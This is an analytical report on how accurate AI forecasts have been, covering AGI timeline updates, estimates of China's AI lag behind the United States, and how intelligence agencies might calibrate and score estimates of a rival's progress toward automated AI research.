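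Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario does not show that its writers were overconfident. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted less plausibility in exchange for detail. A median date should be too early about half the time, and a single scenario gives no ranges that could turn out to be too narrow.

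Their expected dates became later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than he had thought. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

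Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

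If METR's estimate is right, this is better evidence of overconfidence than the 65% grade, because the forecast included a probability and the outcome was far out in its tail. But it is one forecast, and the outcome is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and the August forecast would have done well if the speed-up was 1.3 times. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow further progress, that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

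Between August 2025 and July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus also moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later. This shows that they came to think the earlier date was too soon, but it is not a scored error, because they could move the date back before the question resolves.

### Why the errors point in different directions

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high, while many forecasts of general ability have been too high. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews several forecasts of general ability. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, but none did. The median expert on the institute's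 panel gave the same probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

These forecasts mostly came from different people, which explains part of the contrast. But the same person could make both errors, because a benchmark measures much less than general ability. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so developers can practise on similar tasks and quickly see what works. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Failing to meet this standard in a single occupation would delay AGI, however fast benchmark scores rise.

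Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is large and growing. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests suggest. He writes that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Both findings may be right, since Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR investigated. They may also measure different things, because a company can speed up its research by using AI for many short tasks.

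The pattern has exceptions. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high and had little room to rise, and they badly underestimated the companies' revenue, which is a real-world measure. Forecasters can also agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree on how much the scores reveal. Epoch AI mentions Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, whose predicted dates for AGI differ widely for this reason.

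The timing of the check also creates a bias. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. If ten forecasters each name a different year from 2025 to 2034 and AGI arrives in 2031, a reviewer at the end of 2026 will find two wrong forecasts, both too early, and might conclude that forecasters exaggerate the pace of progress. A reviewer in 2035 will find six that were too early and three that were too late. Benchmark forecasts have a fixed closing date, so they can prove too high or too low the first time they are checked.

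### Dates that cannot yet be scored

The most important forecasts have not yet resolved. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% for those dates. Nothing that happens in the next few years could show whether these forecasts are well calibrated, although an early arrival would count against them.

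Some forecasts will resolve sooner. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a more precise, falsifiable claim and gives it about a 6% chance. The post also calls for intermediate predictions, which would let readers check progress before the final date. Lifland and his colleagues now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive sometime in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of this at somewhat under 50%.

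The forecast by Lifland and his colleagues also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They published it with a call for a pause. If governments or companies heed that call, the forecast will go unscored, as with successful warnings about nuclear weapons.

Small changes in assumptions can move a forecast arrival date by years. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Counting 2,000 hours as a working year, growth from 3 hours and 6 minutes to three years takes about 10.9 doublings, and growth to one year takes about 9.3. Using the same measurements of existing models, steady growth would take about 60 months under his old assumptions and about 37 under the new ones. Lifland and his colleagues admit that it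 is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

Accuracy on short-term questions has not yet helped to identify the best long-term forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The tournament's next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

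## Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI

Claims about how far China trails the United States in AI are easier to check than forecasts of AGI, because most concern systems that already exist. They usually take the form of a lag, the time by which one country's best AI systems trail another's on some measure, but speakers rarely say which measure they mean.

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who study Chinese AI, wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the United States was "a couple years ahead". In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said China was possibly two years behind, and in May Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the US lead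 at two or three years.

The estimates then shrank. In December 2024 Schmidt said that China had caught up over the previous six months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to US models seven to ten months older. In March, two months after DeepSeek released R1, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, thought China was about three months behind in some core technologies. In June David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, guessed three to six months.

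The estimates from 2026 disagree more. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. By June, Sacks had raised his figure to six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article contrasts his estimate with a Stanford University report suggesting that China has largely erased the US advantage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the lag at three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and the model practically matched Anthropic's most advanced one, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article.

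### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI has a daily series that goes back to 2023. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. If U(t) is the best US score on day t and C(t) the best Chinese score, the lag L is the number that satisfies

U(t − L) = C(t)

Epoch AI measures China's lag as the time since the best US model was about as good as the best Chinese model is today. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

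The lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was at least eight months, twice its shortest length. A measurement made just after a big Chinese release will therefore show a shorter lag than the average over a year.

The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking in November found both behind the best US models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated the lag with a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

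p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

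The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyberattacks. That makes the lag about six months overall and about four months on cyber tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got almost the same answer for cyber capabilities, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. AISI also found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro together, it put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated attacks against whole networks.

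People sometimes confuse these figures with Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months; an earlier version put it at three. The two comparisons are related because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But if an American company released an excellent open model, the lag between open and closed models would shrink while China's lag behind the United States stayed the same.

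The table sets the public statements beside the nearest measurements. Those up to January 2026 come from Epoch AI and the last from CAISI.

| Date | Speaker | Stated lag | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Raimondo | about 2 years | no more than 14 months |
| April 2024 | Tsai | possibly 2 years | 13–14 months |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | 2–3 years | up to 14 months |
| December 2024 | Schmidt | China had caught up | at least 4 months |
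| March 2025 | Lee | about 3 months in some core technologies | at least 4 months |
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months | at least 4 months |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | a matter of months | at least 8 months (in December 2025) |
| June 2026 | Sacks | 6–9 months | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |

Until mid-2024 these speakers overestimated the lag by roughly ten months or more. Tsai made the same mistake as the Americans, so national pride doesn't fully explain it. Schmidt then underestimated the lag, since even the shortest lag in Epoch AI's series is four months. Lee's figure is only slightly below four months, and he was talking about only some technologies.

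The 2023 estimate in Foreign Affairs is harder to judge because its meaning is unclear. If it meant that the best Chinese model was about as good as a US model from 2020 or 2021, Epoch AI's index cannot be used to check it, because the index's data start in January 2023. If it meant that China would need at least two years to match GPT-4, it was wrong, since a Chinese model passed GPT-4 less than a year after the article appeared.

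### Which tests, and which systems

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI's suggested eight months. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it reported, and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

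Switching from DeepSeek's tests to CAISI's changed the estimated lag by six months, far more than sampling error would. CAISI puts V4 Pro's score at 800, plus or minus 28 points. US models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points correspond to about half a month of progress.

Developers can train on material that resembles public tests, which would explain why private tests show a longer lag. Leech, who writes about AI evaluation, suggests that Chinese models may do worse than American ones on unfamiliar tasks. However, the research programme SPAR (2026) found that developers in both countries reported scores averaging five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the countries varies almost fivefold depending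 on the metric.

A test can also be too easy to show any gap. For the article in El Financiero, Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most achieved 100% functional accuracy. The test helps buyers compare prices, since Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, but it is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

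Kimi K3 still trailed the best US models on harder tests of cyber capabilities. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. In 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months.

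Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September in rankings by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as American companies released new models.

Some estimates measure the gap in benchmark scores instead of time. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the best Chinese models trailed by 3% on LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best US model 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Converting either percentage into a time lag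 requires knowing how fast scores rise. If the best score rises by one point a month, the 2.3-point gap on LiveBench equals a lag of just over two months. Near the top of a test, where scores barely move, the same gap could represent a year.

All of these comparisons cover systems that outsiders can test. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's average gap of seven. For example, Epoch AI's table dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to December 2024 and its release to April 2025. At the end of 2025, China was therefore at least eight months behind counting from o3's release, or at least 12 counting from its announcement, assuming that the announced and released versions were equally good. A government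 worried about what a rival has in its laboratories would want to compare unreleased systems, but outsiders cannot test those.

### Scoring a statement

A remark such as "China is six to nine months behind" can be scored only after someone fills in the details the speaker left out. A scorable version might be "There is an 80% chance that on 30 June 2026 the best publicly released Chinese model will match the best US model of six to nine months earlier on CAISI's overall scale." This version specifies the measure, the date, the kind of system, and a range with a probability. It also makes clear that the estimate is of the present gap, not of how long China will need to catch up.

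Statisticians have a rule for scoring such ranges, which works like the Brier score in that lower is better:

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, α is the probability that the forecaster gives to a result outside it, and d is how far the result falls outside the range, or zero if it is inside. The penalty grows with the width of the range, and grows much faster with the distance of a miss. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each month outside the range adds ten points to the penalty.

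None of the speakers gave a probability for their range, so the examples below use 80% for each. The 2026 statements are scored twice, using the results for GLM-5.2.

| Statement | Range (months) | Measured lag (months) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, May 2024 | 24–36 | 14 | 112 |
| Sacks, June 2026, overall ability | 6–9 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Sacks, June 2026, cyber | 6–9 | 4.3 | 20 |
| CNAS, 2026, overall ability | 3–12 | 6.2 | 9 |
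| CNAS, 2026, cyber | 3–12 | 4.3 | 9 |

Schmidt's estimate scores very poorly. His range would have been too high even if he had meant unreleased systems and the true lag had been six months longer than the measured one. Sacks's estimate scores better than CNAS's if he meant overall ability and worse if he meant cyber. CNAS may have written "3–12 months" to mean three months in one field and 12 in another, rather than to express uncertainty.

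Whether Sacks was right also depends on the day he spoke. If he spoke before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the best Chinese model that CAISI had reported on was probably DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose American equivalent, GPT-5, was by then ten months old. On that comparison, his range was too low. If he spoke a few days later, he was right, because that one release had cut the lag to about six months.

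### From the present gap to the future one

Any danger that people see in today's best American AI will come from Chinese AI as well in about six months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which puts the present lag at six and a half months. That is a forecast. The time F that China will need to match today's best US model satisfies

C(t + F) = U(t)

and F equals the present lag L only if the lag stays the same. In May 2024 L had reached 14 months. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June with a score of 130 on Epoch AI's index, lost its lead over Chinese models by the following January at the latest, when DeepSeek's R1 scored 139. Someone who had projected the present lag forward would have expected China to take about twice as long as it did.

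The lag could also grow. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that this gap in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. IFP also estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, a good defence against distillation could nearly double the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also treats the shortage of computing power as a huge handicap, noting that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers combined.

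By late November 2026 there were some signs of this. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and suggests that the lag could widen to nine months. In October, however, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst had cited the narrow gap on LiveBench as a reason to doubt that the US lead would last. Neither source gives a date by which the lag should have widened or closed, so readers can't score either view.

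Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, made a forecast in January 2026 that is closer to being scorable. He said there was a under 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years. If his forecast is treated as exactly 20%, his Brier score will be 0.04 if no company does so and 0.64 if one does. The period ends between 2029 and 2031, and a judge will have to decide what counts as overtaking. That may be contentious, since El Financiero already describes China as ahead on some key indicators.

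Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap might be widening. By the middle of the year he sounded more hopeful. Calcalist reports his claim that Z.ai could produce a model comparable to Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027, which sets a deadline of 31 December 2026. The word "could" does not specify a probability, and whether the forecast proves correct may depend on what counts as "comparable". Within weeks of his remark, a Chinese company had matched Fable by the standard that Businessweek applied to Kimi K3, but it fell far short by the standard of the British and American cyber tests.

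### Interests and missing estimates

Many of these speakers wanted something from their audience. Sacks followed his estimate of "six to nine months" with "every month counts", arguing against slowing down American AI. Amodei made his estimate in an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Z.ai, which was planning a second stock market listing, placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI is part of the US government, which also has an interest in the result, but CAISI's commitment to a fixed set of tests limits how much that interest could affect the score.

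The direction of a speaker's bias is hard to predict from their job. An American official can exaggerate the lead to reassure the public or play it down to win support for a policy. A Chinese founder may want to impress investors, but Lin and Tang were both gloomy in January. Journalists also prefer to quote striking claims, so the table probably includes too many extreme statements to give a fair error rate for experts in general.

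The public judgments of US intelligence agencies do not provide a testable estimate of China's lag. In its annual threat assessment of March 2025, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This judgment is about whether the strategy exists, not whether it will succeed, so it could be correct even if China is years behind in 2030. Any estimates the agencies have made of the lag in months are probably classified, so only the agencies can compare them with what CAISI and others later measured.

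## What the record implies for confidence in estimates of a rival's AI timeline

No intelligence agency has published a dated probability for a rival's AI, so this example uses an invented estimate. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an agency estimates a 10% chance that state R will have an AI system able to automate its own AI research by the end of 2028, and states high confidence in this judgment. On the US scale, 10% is "very unlikely", and a busy minister might read no further.

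### Making the event scorable

Nobody could score this forecast as worded. A company might have a system that runs every experiment but needs people to choose them, or one that could do both alone but has never been allowed to. In the second case, "able to" would be true without any demonstration, as with the estimates that the Soviet Union "could" launch a satellite.

A better version would be: "By 31 December 2028, at least one organisation in R will have run AI systems that spent 90 days choosing, carrying out and evaluating the experiments for their successor without human researchers. In those 90 days, the organisation will have made at least as much progress on a fixed set of private tests as its whole staff made in the previous 90 days." Three judges with access to secret evidence could decide by the end of 2030 whether this had happened, and could answer "cannot tell".

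The event is much more likely if its definition still allows people to approve the most expensive experiments, so the agency has to settle the wording before it chooses a probability. If the judges cannot tell whether R succeeded, the agency should record both possible scores, a squared error of 0.01 if R failed and 0.81 if it succeeded. Even a clear answer would test only one forecast, so the minister has to look at how similar forecasts have done.

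### Which record to use

The arithmetic of recalibration is easy:

| Record | What the forecaster stated | Implied chance that R succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence reports, adjusted with a = 2.2 | 10% that R will | 0.8% |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | 10%, between the 0% and 20% groups | 9–16% |
| Survey of NATO officials | 10% that R will | 32% |
| Survey of NATO officials | 90% that R will not | 43% |

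The highest figure is more than 50 times the lowest. The last two rows differ even though they come from the same survey and express the same belief. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and the 43% in the table is the remainder.

None of these records concerns AI, so the choice of record matters much more than the formula. The Canadian forecasts were about politics in the Middle East and Africa, mostly looked no more than a year ahead, and had been reviewed by managers. The surveyed officials gave quick answers, mostly about the present. If the 10% comes from a reviewed report, a correction based on the survey would probably be too large. The survey is a better guide than the Canadian reports if an official gave the number when asked in a meeting.

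Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than 10%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This is sensible for first impressions, but applying it to finished intelligence could cause serious errors, since the Canadian reports needed the opposite correction.

An error rate taken from the survey depends on the share of its statements that were true. That share was probably about half. If so, an official's answer of 10% lowered the odds that a statement was true from even to about 0.47 to 1 (32% against 68%). If only one in ten events like R's success happens, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 0.47 gives a probability of about 5%, not 32%. This assumes that officials would use the scale the same way for rarer events, which they might not, but it shows that much of the 32% may come from the survey's mix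 of questions.

The nuclear estimates of the 1960s are the closest match, since they covered secret or undecided programmes up to ten years ahead. They suggest keeping the 10% roughly unchanged. But the evidence is only 60 judgments at 0% and 20%, many of them about the same countries, and they were more about what governments wanted than what engineers could do. Recent AI forecasts suggest a higher figure, since experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8.6% chance to a mathematics result that arrived on time. An estimate between 10% and 30% might be reasonable.

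### What the choice does to a decision

Whether that range is too wide depends on what the minister might do. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_missed the cost of failing to act on a true one. If p is the chance that R will succeed, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

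If a missed warning costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. With a false alarm costing 1 unit, the figures are:

| Chance that R succeeds | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Canadian record) | 0.99 | 0.03 | wait |
| 10% (as stated) | 0.90 | 0.40 | wait |
| 32% (survey) | 0.68 | 1.28 | act |
| 43% (survey, reversed wording) | 0.57 | 1.72 | act |

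So the Canadian record and the survey lead to opposite advice, although the agency's estimate is the same.

The formula assumes that action always works. If it works only half the time, it prevents only half of the loss, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The survey figure of 32% is then just too low to justify acting, but 43% is still high enough. The minister's decision would depend on whether the analysts were asked if R would succeed or if it would fail.

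The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A minister who can wait three months for better evidence, at little risk, should compare acting now with acting later. For R, whether waiting is low-risk depends on how much warning there would be, which is also the main dispute about using threats to stop a rival.

### Deterrence that depends on detection

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter them all from trying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names fully autonomous AI research as an activity that would clearly justify disruption. That is almost exactly the event in the invented estimate, so a state that followed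 MAIM would need to know when R was close to it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* spells out the assumption that others can monitor for some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they could do this reliably. In his examples, the United States might wrongly conclude that China is racing ahead when it is stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, or US spies might fail to notice a powerful new model design.

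Even a small error rate adds up over time. If each of two powers had a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed a threshold for attack, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence on a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no such threshold is obvious. He and his colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

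Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to escalate in steps, discuss their red lines, and agree on ways to verify each other's activities. The decision rule supports escalating in steps, because a protest or a demand for inspection does little harm if the alarm is false, so a low probability that the alarm is true can justify it.

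The same rule makes the last steps very hard to justify. If a false alarm that led to a strike were three times as bad as a missed warning, the threshold would be 75%. An official who was 90% sure would think the threshold had been met, but in the survey such statements were true only 57% of the time. An agency would need a good record on similar questions before its 90% estimate could justify a strike.

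Supporters of early action can answer that a missed warning might end a country's independence, which would make the threshold tiny. If a missed warning is 99 times as harmful as a needless attack, the threshold is 1%, and of the four figures for R only the Canadian 0.8% falls below it. But a strike on a nuclear-armed state could also be catastrophic, so the ratio is unlikely to be that lopsided. And if states attacked at a threshold of 1%, they would be acting on differences too small for any forecasting record to measure.

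An attack's success is also doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and whether it would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If they are right, a state would find it easier to disrupt a rival's programme than to know when to do so.

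### Dates and ranges

A date needs different treatment from a single probability. Suppose the agency's middle estimate for R is the end of 2030, four years away, and its 80% range runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2034, or from half to twice the expected wait. If R is equally likely to fall before or after that range, the chance of success by the end of 2028 is 10%, which matches the original estimate.

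The agency can use past errors to widen this range without moving the middle. When Canadian analysts gave 90% ranges for city populations, only about 56% contained the true figure. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 2.1 times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, that much widening turns a factor of 2 into 2²·¹³, or about 4.4. The survey of AI forecasts for 2025 suggests much less widening, because 77% of its 80% ranges contained the result.

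| Record | 80% range for R | Chance of success by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | end of 2028 to end of 2034 | 10% |
| AI forecasts for 2025 | late 2028 to spring 2035 | about 12% |
| Analysts' ranges for city populations | late 2027 to mid-2044 | about 27% |

The middle date is the end of 2030 in every row, but greater uncertainty alone can raise the chance of early success from 10% to 27%. An agency that widens its range therefore also makes its near-term warning more serious. Neither record is ideal, because city populations have nothing to do with R and the AI forecasts looked only about a year ahead.

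Moving the middle date would have a larger effect. If the agency made it two years later and kept the same relative spread, the chance of success by the end of 2028 would fall to about 2%. If it made the date two years earlier, the chance would rise to 50%. Such a correction needs good evidence about the direction of past errors, and no such evidence covers all technologies. US analysts predicted that most new Soviet strategic weapons after 1970 would arrive earlier than they did, but that the first Soviet and Chinese nuclear bombs would arrive later than they did. Dated technology forecasts in general were about equally likely to be early or late. AI forecasters have mostly predicted benchmark progress too late, but many have predicted general ability too early, and automated research resembles both.

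The causes of past errors are a better guide to adjusting an estimate than the average error. Analysts predicted dates that were too late when they counted only the uranium they knew about. Counting R's known chips could lead to the same mistake if R has others or needs fewer than expected. Analysts predicted dates that were too early when they assumed a rival's busiest years were normal, and projecting the recent growth of R's data centres could repeat that mistake. An agency should check for both mistakes before it adjusts its estimate.

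If R is a follower, its date is the leader's date plus the lag. Suppose the uncertainty about the leader's date has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of three years, and the uncertainty about the lag one of six months. If the two are independent, the total is

√(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04 years

Perfect knowledge of the lag would reduce this only to 3 years. Better measurements of how far R trails would therefore barely narrow the range of dates, though they are useful for other decisions. The lag may also change. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country that automated AI research could leap far ahead of its rivals.

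### What each confidence level could require

The agency's "high confidence" should give the minister information that the 10% does not. According to the National Intelligence University, US agencies' guidance mainly emphasizes the quality of sources. ODNI's *ICD 203* directs analysts to note what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and to explain how much a judgment depends on its assumptions. For R, the agency might add that the 10% would become 25% if R obtained twice as many advanced chips.

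An agency could also define the label itself for AI timelines, with tests like these:

| Level | Evidence about R's unreleased systems | Checks on the analysis | Chance that the estimate will cross the decision threshold within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | none, or a single source that nobody can check | none needed | above 20%, or unknown |
| Moderate | indirect, from two independent kinds of source | a second team, working separately, reaches a similar probability | 5–20% |
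| High | direct, less than six months old, and confirmed by a source with separate access | as for moderate, plus a search for deception and a good score on at least 30 similar questions | below 5% |

A judgment would have to pass every test for its level. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but readers would know what they meant and could check some of them later. The last column is the most useful to a minister, who could use it to see whether waiting is likely to change the advice.

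Analysts can work out the last column from milestones. Suppose R is likely to reach a certain milestone by the end of 2027 if it is on course for success in 2028. The analysts give the milestone an 80% chance if R will succeed and 20% if it will not. The overall chance that R reaches it is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

If R reaches it, the chance of success rises to 8/26, or 31%. If R does not, the chance falls to 2/74, or 3%. The estimate therefore has a 26% chance of being above the 20% threshold within a year. By the last test, the agency should have low confidence in its 10% estimate, however good its sources are.

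High confidence would be rare under these rules. An agency that relied on chip purchases and published models could claim moderate confidence at most, because it couldn't see what R's researchers were using privately. Some officials would dislike seeing "low confidence" on nearly every AI estimate, and the label would become less useful if it never changed. But the 2007 briefing on the Syrian reactor shows that a label alone can be misread, so the agency should print its reasons alongside it.

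### Keeping score with short-term questions

One requirement for high confidence is a scored record of forecasts, which an agency can start keeping now. As early as the 1970s, Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can*, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. Mandel and Barnes argue that an objective scorecard could stop agencies from overreacting to their latest failure, a pattern in which they tolerate more false alarms after a missed warning and fewer after a false alarm.

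For R, the agency could ask its analysts a new set of questions every three months:

- Will the best model that R releases in the next six months match the best US model of a year ago on a fixed set of private tests?
- Will R's largest data centre use more than a stated amount of power by the end of the year?
- Will any leading company in R stop publishing its models?
- What would R's best unreleased model score on the tests today?

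The agency could answer the last question once the model was released, which would test how well its analysts judge a rival's secret work. It should give half of the analysts each yes-or-no question with the wording reversed, to detect a bias towards answering yes. It should also compare the analysts' scores with those of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the trend.

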